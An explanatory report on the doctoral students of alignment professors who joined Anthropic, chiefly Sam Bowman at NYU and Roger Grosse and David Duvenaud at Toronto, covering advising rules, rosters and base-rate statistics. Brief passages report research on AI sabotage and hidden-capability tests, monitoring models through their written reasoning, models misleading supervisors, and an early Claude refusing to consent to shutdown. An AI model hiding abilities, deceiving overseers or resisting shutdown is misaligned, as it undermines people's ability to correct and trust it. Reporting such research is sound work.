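# What happened to the doctoral students of alignment advisors who left for frontier AI companies

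## What a student loses when an advisor leaves, and how to count who followed

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. University groups do part of this work. In a typical group, one professor supervises a few doctoral students and perhaps a postdoc. As the doctoral students' advisor, the professor trains them in research and judges when they have earned the PhD. Since 2022, several professors who ran alignment groups, or groups in the neighbouring field of robust machine learning (keeping models reliable when their inputs are unusual or hostile), have taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These are three of the "frontier companies", which train the most capable general AI models. Some of the professors took leave from their universities, and others took the company job part-time.

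No published study has traced what happened to the doctoral students of alignment advisors who left for frontier AI companies. The evidence is scattered across lab pages, theses, university records and people's own accounts of their careers, and it is easy to misread. Many machine-learning graduates join AI companies regardless of who advised them, so a student who joins the advisor's new employer might have done so even if the advisor had stayed.

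### What an advisor controls

A doctoral student depends heavily on one professor, the advisor. Under UC Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science handbook, the *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), the advisor supervises and evaluates the research, decides when the thesis is ready for approval, and is the first person to ask about funding. The advisor also chairs the dissertation committee, the small panel of professors that examines the thesis. A Berkeley student cannot get a degree without a permanent advisor.

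The money usually comes from the professor's grants, as a salary for research assistance. Berkeley warns students that their summer pay in particular depends on the advisor, and it has only a limited fund for students whose advisor is temporarily short of money. The topic often comes from the professor too. University of Toronto's *Graduate Supervision Guidelines* (2017) make the supervisor responsible for helping the student choose a topic that fits the normal length of the programme, and note that in some groups the project must fit within the laboratory's existing research. When the professor leaves, such a project may lose the only person in the department who knows it well.

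In MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, a student also needs the supervisor's approval at the start and end of a thesis. At the start, the supervisor signs the *Doctoral Thesis Supervisor Agreement* (2021), a one-page form accepting the proposal and promising to help guide the research and evaluate the result. At the end, the department will not accept a final thesis that the supervisor has not approved, according to MIT's *Materials and Forms for Graduate Students*. NYU's *Academic Policies* require approval from the adviser and two other readers before a student can defend the dissertation. The defense must have at least five examiners, three of them full-time members of the Faculty of Arts and Science, so a professor who has given up a full-time post there no longer counts towards the three.

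No regulation covers references, but they may matter most to a student's career. Academic employers expect a letter from the advisor, and a company employee can recommend people for jobs there. Sam Bowman, an NYU professor who took a job at Anthropic, says on his NYU advising page that he can give Anthropic referrals only for people he has worked with directly for several months. His own students are among the people most likely to meet that condition. So students who lose some supervision when their advisor leaves may also have a better chance of getting a job at the advisor's company.

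Postdocs already have their doctorates, so they don't need a committee or a signature. But they work on fixed-term contracts, commonly funded by the professor's grants, and can quickly lose their salary, their project and a current reference when the professor leaves. They can also take a company job the next month without abandoning a degree, which is a reason to count them separately from PhD students.

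### Leave, dual appointment, resignation, return

A professor on a leave of absence works elsewhere for a set time and keeps the university post. The University of California's *APM 759 Issuance Letter* (2022) lists the opportunity to work at a for-profit company among the reasons faculty may request unpaid leave. The university's policy, *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025), limits such leave to one year. The university may renew it for up to a year at a time, though not indefinitely, and normally lets only tenured faculty stay away longer. A professor on leave remains a university employee, bound by its rules on outside work.

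Other universities set a firmer limit. MIT's *7.5 Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief* (2025) allows one academic year of unpaid professional leave, which the dean may extend by a second. A longer leave requires extraordinary circumstances and the Provost's approval. Harvard limits leave to one year plus one renewal across the university, according to its school of public health (Harvard Chan School, 2023). A professor who has not returned by then loses the appointment.

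Rules on the length of leave contain little about students. MIT expects professors released from teaching because of a new child to keep advising theses, but its paragraph on professional leave doesn't state this expectation. The duty to students appears instead in rules on supervision. Toronto asks supervisors to arrange continuity before a long absence. In its view, a professor on research leave can still read drafts by email, and if this fails, the student should get an acting supervisor, often from the existing committee. Harvard SEAS goes further. Under its *PhD Research Advisors, Committees, and Meetings* (2019), which governs engineering and computer science, another committee member should take over as chair when an advisor is away for a substantial period.

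In a dual appointment, the professor holds the university post and the company job at once. The professor keeps the formal right to supervise but has less time to do it. Harvard's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) treat a cut in a professor's working time much like a leave of more than about three months, and call for a review of how it would affect the professor's research. The exact university title matters. Columbia University's *Faculty Advising of the Dissertation* allows an adjunct (someone with a limited teaching or research appointment) only to co-advise, with a full-time professor as primary advisor. Berkeley lets an adjunct in the department advise if the Graduate Division grants an exception.

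An advisor who resigns can sometimes keep supervising students. Columbia allows a departed advisor to go on advising dissertations already under way. Under Brown University's *Dissertation Advisors and Committee*, students must normally look for a new advisor, although the department chair may let the old one continue if the student also has some supervision on campus. Under University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Emeritus & Resigned Faculty*, a professor who resigns may keep chairing the committee of a student who has reached candidacy, the stage at which a student has passed the qualifying requirements and has mainly the dissertation left. A fourth-year student and a first-year student in the same group can therefore have quite different rights when their advisor resigns.

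A professor who returns from leave has full authority to supervise again, but by then some of the students may have graduated or moved to another advisor.

### What can happen to the student

The least disruptive outcome is remote advising, where the professor keeps the student and they meet by video. If the rules or the professor's hours do not allow that, a second professor may join as co-advisor. Berkeley accepts a distinguished person from off campus as research advisor if a member of its Senate faculty co-advises, so a professor who had left for a company could in principle stay on in that role. Otherwise the student needs a new advisor. Harvard SEAS gives students one full semester to find one, and they can pay for that semester by teaching. It asks them to withdraw if they have not found one by then.

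In *What do you do when your advisor leaves?*, Gordon recounts that her advisor left the University of Texas at the end of her third year, after she had reached candidacy. Her research was so closely tied to his that she saw two choices, which were to start a new project with a new advisor or to quit. She finished her doctorate in botany in 2003 under two supervisors. A PLOS account for early-career researchers lists what a student who stays behind may face, including lost equipment, smaller samples, a thesis with fewer experiments than planned, or a master's degree in place of the PhD. An advisor's departure can hasten graduation as well as delay it, because a student close to finishing may write up whatever already exists.

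A student who follows the advisor can also lose research time. Cherry G. was in her second year at MIT when her advisor told his group of 15 that he was moving to ETH Zurich (*My advisor left MIT during my PhD*, 2020). She moved too, arriving in the middle of her third year, but the laboratory there could not yet run her experiments and her research slowed almost to a halt. She later returned to MIT and finished her PhD with her advisor supervising from Switzerland.

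These people chose to write about what happened to them, and some of their troubles were specific to laboratory and field science. A machine-learning student has no lab animals or bench space to lose, but can still lose computing time and easy conversation about current work, since companies tend to keep what their staff produce. Bowman mentions on his NYU page that he and a co-author could not take any code or data from a project done during a Google internship.

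Cherry G. could move with her advisor because he was going to another university. Chaowei Xiao, a computer scientist who works on the safety and robustness of AI systems, also changed universities, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison to Johns Hopkins University. In March 2026 the people page of his group, SaFo Lab, listed five PhD students. Two of them, Xiaogeng Liu and Zhengyue Zhao, were listed as Johns Hopkins students who had transferred from Wisconsin. Yingzi Ma was still a student at Wisconsin. The other two were at Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Georgia, each with a co-advisor.

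Xiao is also a faculty researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, but no student could have transferred there, because a transfer requires another university to admit the student, recognise earlier work and award the degree. A student whose advisor leaves for a company can stay enrolled under one of the arrangements above, perhaps with an internship at the company, or give up the degree for a job. A student who wants both the degree and a job at the company will usually have to finish the degree first, and so may join years after the advisor.

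### Counting who followed

A PhD student or postdoc counts as a follower if the advisor was supervising them on the day the advisor started at the company and they took a job there after that day. The count has to start from a full list of everyone the advisor was supervising that day. Searching the company's staff for the advisor's former students would find the followers but not show how many others there were.

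Lab pages are the obvious source for a roster, but they can make the share of students who followed an advisor look too high or too low. Groups write them to attract applicants and rarely record who quit. The SaFo Lab page had no list of alumni and no dates, so it would not have shown a student who had left without a degree, and a reader could not work out who was in the group when Xiao moved. If three of a group's eight students joined the advisor's company and two dropped out, leaving the dropouts off the page would change the count from three out of eight to three out of six. Pages also go out of date, so a graduate who now works at the company may still be listed as a student. As late as November 2025, Bowman's page still had a notice that he was not recruiting for 2023–24 or 2024–25. Archived copies from around the time the advisor left help with both problems, as do theses, which normally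 name the advisor and the year.

The table then lists each person on the roster with their next post and time to degree (the years from starting the PhD to finishing it). Unknown outcomes stay in the table as unknown. With three known followers and two people untraced, the true number is between three and five. Students who have not yet finished need a separate category, because most of them have not had the chance to follow an advisor.

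Whether a student finished late depends on how long a doctorate normally takes. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, runs the yearly *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, which covers new doctorate recipients. The 2024 edition of NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* puts the median time in computer science at 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from the start of any graduate study. The median from the start of the programme was also 5.7 years in 2023, and it was 5.8 in 2022. A student who takes six years is therefore ordinary, and a two-year leave can cover about a third of a doctorate. The survey includes only people who finished, so it cannot show how many gave up. According to Brown's guidance, gaps in advising tend to raise that number and lengthen the degree,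 and researchers have examined this claim in other fields.

The last step is to compare the followers with a base rate, the share of comparable graduates who join such companies although their advisor did not. Take a hypothetical group of eight, three of whom join the advisor's company, and assume that each had a 10% chance of ending up there anyway. The expected number is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the eight decisions are independent, the chance of exactly *k* joining is

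C(8, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(8−*k*),

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of eight. This gives 43.0% for nobody, 38.3% for one person and 14.9% for two. Three or more takes up the remaining 3.8%, or about 4%. On these assumptions three followers would be rather surprising without some effect of the advisor's move.

The result depends heavily on the 10% base rate. At 20%, the expected number doubles to 1.6 and the chance of three or more rises to about 20%, so that outcome would not be surprising. A base rate for all computer science doctorates is probably too low for students who already work on the problems that a frontier company hires for. The rate also has to be for joining the advisor's new company, since the rate for joining any AI company would be higher and would understate how unusual the followers are.

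The students' outcomes are probably not independent either. Members of one group share a topic, so whether a company is hiring for that topic in a given year affects all of them. They also know each other, so the first to be hired can refer the next. Suppose that in half of all years the company wants the group's skills and each student has a 20% chance of being hired, while in the other half it hires none of them. Each student's average chance is still 10% and the expected number of hires is still 0.8, but three or more now join about 10% of the time, even if the advisor has no influence.

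Choosing which group to examine can mislead in the same way. If there are ten such groups of eight, decisions are independent, and the true base rate is 10%, the chance that at least one group has three or more apparent followers is about one in three. A striking group that was counted only after someone noticed it is therefore weak evidence. The count is stronger evidence when it covers every departed advisor, including those whom nobody followed.

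## Sam Bowman's group at New York University after he joined Anthropic

Sam Bowman, who studies language models, has been on the faculty of New York University (NYU) since 2016. In summer 2022 he went on research leave and began working at Anthropic, leaving doctoral students without a full-time advisor partway through their PhDs. He founded a new alignment group at NYU after starting at Anthropic, and some people came to NYU to work with him when he was already spending most of his time elsewhere.

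### A visit that became a long-term leave

In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, written before he went to Anthropic, Bowman described plans for a research center that would run alignment experiments on large language models, modelled on the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He warned applicants that he would be "less of a hands-on mentor next year than in future years" because he would also be a visitor at Anthropic. He therefore wanted his first few hires to be fairly independent and able to work with a few peers.

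The wording suggests that Bowman expected to return before long. He still seemed to expect this in February 2023, when he told Chris Potts, his former doctoral supervisor at Stanford, that he planned to talk to more people in AI policy as his sabbatical ended (Potts 2023, *Podcast episode*). The return date then kept changing. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* profile lists his leave as "through at least Spring 2025", and his own NYU page gives "2022 through at least 2025". On his personal site, he now calls it a "long-term leave" and gives no end date. It has lasted four years so far, twice what MIT and Harvard normally allow. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2022 could have expected one year of lighter supervision, but Bowman has now been away for most of the normal length of a doctorate.

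Bowman was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he announced the NYU Alignment Research Group. About a dozen researchers had signed on, including PhD students and research scientists, and he expected the group to take a couple more PhD students in the next application round. He then stopped recruiting students, visitors and staff for 2023–24 and 2024–25, and directed applicants to the group's other faculty and senior researchers. On his NYU page, he said he would continue advising research there but would not accept new students. His personal site lists him as leading the group from 2022 to 2024.

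Bowman has said less about advising from Anthropic. In the podcast, Potts asked how he was inspiring the junior people he worked with, especially those starting graduate school. Bowman answered that he was very grateful to be on sabbatical that year, because commercial interest in language models had made this uniquely tricky. He then suggested research that commercial incentives might not reward, such as charting what the models can and cannot do. He didn't say how or how often he met with his own students.

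A job advert from the same months gives a better idea of how the group would work without Bowman on site. In NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, he planned to hire at least one person to start between March and September 2023. That person would lead or oversee projects with the help of more junior students and staff, and needed experience mentoring junior researchers. So someone other than Bowman would have done a good part of the daily supervision, as senior postdocs do in many large groups whose professor is on site. But the appointment was for one year, renewable, so a doctoral student could easily outlast the person standing in for the advisor.

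### The students he left behind

The NYU Center for Data Science's *People* directory, the best evidence of whom Bowman was supervising in summer 2022, lists three doctoral students who were probably in his group by then.

| PhD student | Advisors | Finished | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelica Chen | Kyunghyun Cho and Sam Bowman | Not given by NYU | Not given by NYU |
| Nikita Nangia | Sam Bowman | Yes, year not given | Not given by NYU |
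| Jason Phang | Sam Bowman, Kyunghyun Cho and Krzysztof Geras | Not given by NYU | Not given by NYU |

The word "probably" is needed because the directory has no start dates. Bowman lists all three as co-authors of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey paper, among his 2023 publications. Research takes months to reach print, so the three were most likely working with him around the time he left, but the paper is poor evidence that he was still supervising them closely in 2023.

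Nangia had the most to lose, since Bowman was her only listed advisor. Her NYU Center for Data Science profile now lists her as a PhD alumna, still with Bowman as her advisor. The older directory lists her as a current student alongside Jacob Pfau, who arrived in autumn 2022. If NYU kept that directory up to date, she finished after Bowman's leave began and without a formal change of advisor. But NYU may have been slow to move her to the alumni list, and without the year of her thesis, we can't tell whether she finished late.

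Chen and Phang each had at least one other advisor at NYU. The same directory lists at least 18 doctoral students with two or more advisors, most of whom had no connection with Bowman, so this shouldn't be read as the university's response to his departure. Phang worked on medical imaging as well as language, which is enough to explain the choice of Geras, whose other students in the directory also work on medical images. Long before he went on leave, while still an assistant professor, Bowman told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that he was open to co-advising students who cared about AI risk but wanted to use methods other than his. Whatever the reason for it, co-advising protected Chen and Phang, because a professor who already knew their work was still in the department.

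The list is almost certainly incomplete, because Bowman's appointment covers linguistics and computer science as well as data science, and a data science directory would miss students in the other two departments. Joint papers aren't enough to identify the missing students. For example, Alicia Parrish wrote several papers with Bowman, but Tal Linzen's Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab at NYU lists her among its alumni, with Google as her next post. She may have had more than one supervisor, or only collaborated with Bowman. A person belongs on the list only if a thesis, a university page or their own CV names him as an advisor.

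### The people who came afterwards

Three people can be placed on the second list, which is for those who started after Bowman had gone to Anthropic.

| Person | Position at NYU | Advisors | Finished | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Pfau | PhD student from autumn 2022 | Sam Bowman and He He | Not yet | Research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, while a PhD student |
| Shi Feng | Postdoc | Sam Bowman and He He | 2024 | Assistant professor at George Washington University |
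| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoc | Sam Bowman | Not given | Research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute |

Only Pfau has a published start date. When Bowman founded the group, he listed its first members as a collaborating professor, an outside advisor, research scientists and PhD students. He had no category for postdocs, so Feng and Cooper Stickland most likely joined later. Cooper Stickland's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, confirms that he was a postdoc with Bowman but gives no dates, so his placement is provisional. The group began with about a dozen people, most of whom are not listed here.

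Pfau came to NYU after a master's degree in philosophy at Edinburgh and earlier studies in mathematics and computer science. His CV lists a PhD in the "Bowman Lab" from autumn 2022, a few months after Bowman's leave began, so Bowman was never his full-time advisor. From the start, Pfau had a second advisor, He He, an assistant professor of computer science and data science. The NYU directory listed both as his supervisors while he was working on showing how language models fail to generalize honestly.

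Jacob Pfau's page on the NYU Center for Data Science site has since been partly changed. The faculty advisor field now lists only He He, but the biography below it still has Pfau working under both Bowman and He He. The simplest explanation is that NYU updated the field but not the biography. If so, He He took over the formal role, and Pfau did not have to find a professor who was new to his project. The page gives no date for the change, so it is unclear how long Bowman continued to supervise Pfau or whether they still meet.

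Pfau also took a job before finishing. His MATS profile describes him as both a PhD student at NYU and a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. By August 2025, just under three years into the doctorate, he was posting lists of research problems online for AISI's Alignment Project. His AISI work is close to what he studied at NYU. It includes research on whether people can monitor an AI system by reading its written reasoning, and Bowman founded the NYU group partly to study the gap between a model's stated reasoning and its behavior. Pfau reached the four-year mark in autumn 2026, well short of the median for a computer science doctorate, so he is not yet late. If he does take longer than usual, the AISI job will be as plausible a cause as the absence of an advisor.

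Feng had completed a PhD at the University of Maryland and a postdoc at the University of Chicago before coming to NYU, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Shi Feng* profile. MATS's *Shi Feng & Eyon Jang* page describes his NYU position as a postdoc in the Alignment Research Group under Bowman. His co-advisor was He He. Feng left in 2024 for a faculty job at George Washington University. He continued to work on scalable oversight, which Bowman's 2023 advert had named as the group's main interest. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on work that they cannot easily check themselves. On his site, Feng describes his approach as designing ways of finding the truth for AI systems and with them.

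Coefficient Giving has since awarded $820,000 to Feng's new lab and $680,000 to his collaborator Kianté Brantley at Harvard to study when and how AI models learn to mislead the people supervising them, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had also paid for the first project of Bowman's NYU group. Feng's postdoc under a professor on leave led to an academic job and a new alignment lab. It's hard to say how much Bowman's absence mattered to him. Feng arrived as an experienced researcher and had a second advisor on campus, so he needed much less supervision than a first-year student.

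### How the group carried on

In his founding post, Bowman wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". This largely explains how his own lab survived. The Alignment Research Group had no separate building or degree programme that depended on him. Its students belonged to NYU departments, and a new postdoc also joined the Center for Data Science, a machine learning lab with eighteen professors, and a language group with five. These provided desks, visiting speakers and sometimes more than 30 high-end graphics processors (the chips used to train and run models). None of them had to close when Bowman went on leave. Because a label takes almost no effort to keep, the survival of the group's name is weaker evidence that the group itself survived.

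The group needed a professor who would take on students, and He He did. She was a natural choice because she already had her own funding for alignment work. In April 2022, shortly before Bowman's leave, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for alignment projects at many universities. Bowman was among the recipients, for work on improving human feedback to AI systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists He He as a recipient in the same round, under a separate heading for truthful and honest AI. Neither funder published individual amounts. She has continued to recruit, with room for one or two new PhD students in a recent admissions round, and she invites prospective postdocs to write to her.

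Mengye Ren, another assistant professor of computer science and data science, joined her in leading the group. The data science directory lists Ren as the only advisor of one doctoral student, Ryan Teehan. Kejian Shi, who worked with Bowman in the group as an undergraduate and then did a master's degree at Yale, still describes being actively involved in the group's research.

Outside funding went mainly to hiring researchers and collecting data. Open Philanthropy financed the group's first project, which drew on a proposal called AI safety via debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that a good argument will expose a mistake the judge would have missed alone. Bowman used the money to hire researchers and was prepared to match industry salaries for a strong candidate. Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years for a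 dataset and methods for alignment research that Bowman would lead. It paid that grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, rather than to NYU. In July 2026, the group received an unrestricted $25,000 from Microsoft when it joined an alliance of outside experts who test AI systems for weaknesses.

These last two sums are small for a research group. The 2023 advert offered a postdoc at least $90,000 a year. At that rate, the $40,000 grant would cover a little over five months of one salary, and Microsoft's gift a little over three, before benefits or overheads. The size of Open Philanthropy's other grants to Bowman would matter far more, but his share can't be worked out from the $14.5 million total for the whole round.

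Money may not have been the main constraint. In a comment on a proposal to find talent and logistical support for his planned group, Bowman wrote that his lab was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support for now". A grant cannot easily replace a professor's time, and by 2023 Bowman was taking no new students. The group's capacity to train PhDs then depended on how many students He He and Ren could supervise.

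### Who leads it now

NYU and Bowman differ on whether he still leads the Alignment Research Group. On 30 July 2026, NYU (2026) announced the Microsoft gift and named Bowman, He He and Ren as leaders of the group. It gave Bowman's title as associate professor and did not mention his leave or Anthropic. On his personal site, Bowman says he led the group from 2022 to 2024.

Bowman's own account is the better evidence for what he was doing because it is specific, he wrote it about himself, and he seems to have changed it on purpose. In an earlier version of his site, he described himself as on leave but still a co-leader of the group. In the later version, he separates the appointment he still holds from the group he used to lead. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* biography goes a little further, with the phrase "When I was active at NYU", but it repeats much of his site almost word for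 word, so it adds little independent confirmation. His old NYU page, apparently out of date, still lists him as a co-leader.

NYU's announcement may be formally correct, since Bowman still holds his post. NYU Courant's *Natural Language Processing* page, which includes a colleague with a 2026 date, still lists him among the faculty, so the university has no administrative reason to remove his name from a group he founded. A reader would count three professors supervising alignment students in the group in 2026 from the announcement, but only two after taking Bowman's dates into account. University records are reliable on who holds a title or an appointment, but a thesis, a dated CV or a statement by the professor is much better evidence of who is supervising students.

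### Who followed him to Anthropic

None of the people on either list is known to have joined Anthropic. Bowman was probably supervising three doctoral students when he left, and NYU gives no next post for any of them, so anywhere from zero to three could have followed him. The three who came afterwards can't be followers, because Bowman was already at Anthropic when they started. They are still informative because they had a close connection to a research leader at the company and all took jobs elsewhere, two at a government institute and one at a university.

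Several people with NYU connections went to Anthropic and could be mistaken for students who followed Bowman there. Ethan Perez is the best known. In the February 2023 podcast, Bowman called him an "NYU alum now at Anthropic" and credited him with leading the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The project had started with a few NYU collaborators. Perez had earlier used an NYU email address to recruit interns in *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*. Bowman worked with Perez but did not describe him as his student. Without a record of his advisors and dates, Perez can't count as a student who followed Bowman.

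Pavel Izmailov belonged to a different group, led by his advisor, Andrew Gordon Wilson. NYU's page for Wilson's lab lists Izmailov as an alumnus who is now both an assistant professor at NYU and a scientist at Anthropic. His two jobs link the university and the company in much the same way as Bowman's leave does. Yanda Chen, who completed a PhD in 2024, also works at Anthropic. Chen was not Bowman's student, but one of the leaders of Bowman's group, He He, co-advised Chen with Kathleen McKeown and Zhou Yu.

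He He's graduates give a rough idea of how often doctoral students join Anthropic when their advisor stays in academia. She remained at NYU, and of her three doctoral students who finished in 2024, one is now at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind and one at Meta. Three people are far too few for a reliable base rate, but they show that a single student of Bowman's joining Anthropic would be weak evidence that his move was the reason. If each of his three known students had a 10% chance of joining Anthropic anyway, the chance that at least one would join is 27%. If each had a one in three chance, the rate among He He's 2024 graduates, the figure would be about 70%.

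## Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Toronto, who kept or resumed their university posts

David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, both computer science professors at the University of Toronto, were working on alignment at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and neither gave up his university post. Duvenaud took leave and returned after about a year and a half. Grosse still holds both jobs. Two of Grosse's doctoral students also worked at Anthropic during their PhDs, for a time alongside him. There is no sign that any of Bowman's students at NYU did this.

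Duvenaud and Grosse had been writing papers together since 2013. Around 2017, as Duvenaud told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025), they decided to try to contribute to AI safety, and both took on PhD students. A student who joined either group to work on safety had a second professor in the department with the same interest, until both professors went to the same company.

### One leave and one dual appointment

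Duvenaud's CV, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud* (2026), dates his job at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. MATS's *David Duvenaud* profile also dates the sabbatical to 2023–2024. He led a team of five that designed tests of whether a model could secretly undermine the people relying on it, for example by hiding a dangerous ability or steering someone towards a bad decision. Anthropic needed the tests to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. University of Toronto's *David Duvenaud* still lists him as "On Leave", but the statistics department, where he has a joint appointment, seems not to have updated that page.

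He was away for 16 or 17 months, about a quarter of the time a computer science doctorate usually takes in the United States. A student near the end of the degree might have graduated before he returned, but a second-year student could expect him back for most of the thesis. He hasn't described how he supervised students from Anthropic. Unlike Bowman, he seems to have kept recruiting. In November 2023, five months into the leave, he updated his Toronto recruiting page, *How to join my research group*, with a note telling applicants what he now wanted to work on. Toronto's computer science department takes applications in the fall, so a student who applied then would normally have started in fall 2024, as he was returning.

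Grosse's start date at Anthropic is less clear because he has not published it. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, he described himself as a visiting researcher there. His University of Toronto page now lists him as an associate professor and a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. At Anthropic he works on training data attribution, which means finding out which training examples led a model to do something.

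Grosse has kept much of what a full-time professor has. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, renewed his AI research chair in 2023, according to his CIFAR profile. According to his University of Toronto group page, he is open to taking new graduate students but not postdocs, whom he encourages to apply through the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre that he and Duvenaud helped to found.

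### The students in the two groups

Four doctoral students can be placed in the two groups from their own pages or from what their advisor has said.

| PhD student | Advisors | Finished | Time to degree | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cem Anil | Roger Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton | Yes, date not given | About five years, if he finished in 2024 | Research scientist at Anthropic |
| Juhan Bae | Roger Grosse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
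| Xuchan (Jenny) Bao | Roger Grosse | Not yet, on a page that lists a 2025 paper | Not yet known | None yet |
| Dami Choi | Chris Maddison and David Duvenaud | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No student is listed under both Grosse and Duvenaud, so none is counted twice. If the list were extended, Paul Vicol and Jonathan Lorraine would be the most likely joint students, since both wrote papers with the two professors in 2019 and 2022. But joint papers don't establish who supervised them, or whether they were still students when the professors began their company jobs.

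The two groups were almost certainly larger than this. Duvenaud says he usually takes about one graduate student a year. If all of them were doctoral students and took the US median of 5.7 years, he would have five or six at any time. Some take a master's degree instead, so the real number may be lower, but he probably had more than the one student named here. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Kristjanson Duvenaud* entry, two of his earlier students, Chris Cremer and Will Grathwohl, finished in 2020 and 2021, before he left for Anthropic.

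Choi's undated page, *Dami Choi*, describes Choi as a fifth-year PhD student. Choi and Duvenaud published together in 2023 and 2024, so Choi was probably one of his students when his leave began. Maddison, as co-advisor, gave Choi some protection, as Kyunghyun Cho did for Angelica Chen and Jason Phang at NYU. The 2023 paper, on how an outsider could check what data a developer had used to train a model, also suited Duvenaud's new interests.

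Bao had written a paper with Grosse by 2019 and another with Anil by 2021, so she was probably in the group before Grosse began working for Anthropic, although the start date of her doctorate is unknown. She still names Grosse as her supervisor in *Xuchan (Jenny) Bao* and lists a 2025 preprint with him on the mathematics of training neural networks. The preprint is modest evidence that Grosse kept doing research with a student at the university after he joined the company.

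Based on these records, one of the four took a job at Anthropic after the PhD. Bae and Choi may have too, so the total is between one and three. Bao had not finished the PhD and should be counted separately.

### Cem Anil and Juhan Bae

Anil graduated first in his class in engineering science at Toronto in 2019 and stayed for a doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton. On his undated University of Toronto page, he describes the PhD as recently completed, and the newest paper listed there is from October 2024. If he finished around then, the doctorate took about five years at most, which is not long by US standards. He and Grosse are now both on the Alignment Science team.

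It is less clear when Anil started at Anthropic. In the December 2023 talk, Grosse called Anil and Bae "both students of mine who were working at Anthropic", but he didn't say whether they were interns or employees, or who had arrived first. The study he was presenting had come out earlier that year, so both students must have been involved with the company by some point in 2023. Anil took his permanent post after that, which suggests he followed his advisor, unless he was already working at Anthropic when Grosse's visit began.

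Anil might well have been hired without Grosse. In 2022 he co-authored the paper on Minerva, a language model for mathematical and scientific problems, and was lead author of another on whether language models can extend what they learn from short problems to longer ones. Grosse was not an author of either. People also join Anthropic from Toronto after working in fields far from alignment. The *Student Alumni* page of the university's theoretical computer science group lists Soroush Ebadian, a PhD graduate, as a researcher at Anthropic.

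Bae's record has more gaps. He and Grosse co-wrote a paper around 2021, so he was probably in the group well before 2023. Grosse said that the Anthropic study "relies heavily on Juhan's PhD work". In May 2024, Bae, Lin and Grosse published *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which lists Bae's affiliations as Toronto and the Vector Institute, and also lists Anthropic for Grosse. Bae therefore seems to have returned to the university after working at the company, or never to have left it. The computer science index dblp lists several conference papers from 2025 on its *Juhan Bae* page, but they do not show whether he had finished the doctorate or who was paying him.

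The 2024 paper addresses a problem Grosse had raised in his talk. The usual method assumes that training has settled on a single best version of the model, which is not true of modern neural networks. Grosse also wanted to study fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. The method Bae developed with Lin and Grosse can handle models that have not settled and models trained in several stages. The research started in Bae's doctorate, moved to Anthropic for the large-scale study, and continued in a paper from the university.

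### How advising worked inside the company

Machine-learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior person who guided it last. In Anil's earlier Toronto papers with Grosse, such as the one on prover-verifier games, a method for training models to give answers that can be checked, Anil was first and Grosse last. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists Grosse first, followed by Bae and Anil, and marks the three as equal contributors. Bowman, who was also at the company, is last, where an advisor would normally be. Grosse seems to have worked alongside his students on this project.

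The study asked which training examples most affect what a model produces. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but it would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the answer with calculus. Suppose that we give one training example, *z*, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters of the model, θ*, then shift at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(*z*),

where ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the model's error on that example, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total error curves around the best parameters. From this shift in the parameters, one can estimate how much more or less likely a particular answer becomes.

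H is hard to work with because it has a row and a column for every parameter, which comes to about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers for the largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae, Anil and their colleagues used an approximation that avoids writing it out. They found that a model with about 800 million parameters was mostly influenced by text that shared words with the question, while larger models drew on text with related ideas. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude refused to consent to being shut down, the most influential texts included a science-fiction passage about the computer HAL and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. Surprisingly, text that gave a fact in the opposite order from the question had almost no influence. Grosse reported that other researchers had since confirmed this by training models on facts in one order and testing them in the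 other.

A university group could hardly have done this alone in 2023. The work required the model's parameters and training data, and each search covered about 10 million pieces of text. Grosse said that earlier studies had used models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters, and that the interesting patterns appeared only in much larger ones. With a model small enough for a university, the three might have concluded that influence came mainly from matching words. They also relied on Nelson Elhage, an Anthropic engineer who built the core software.

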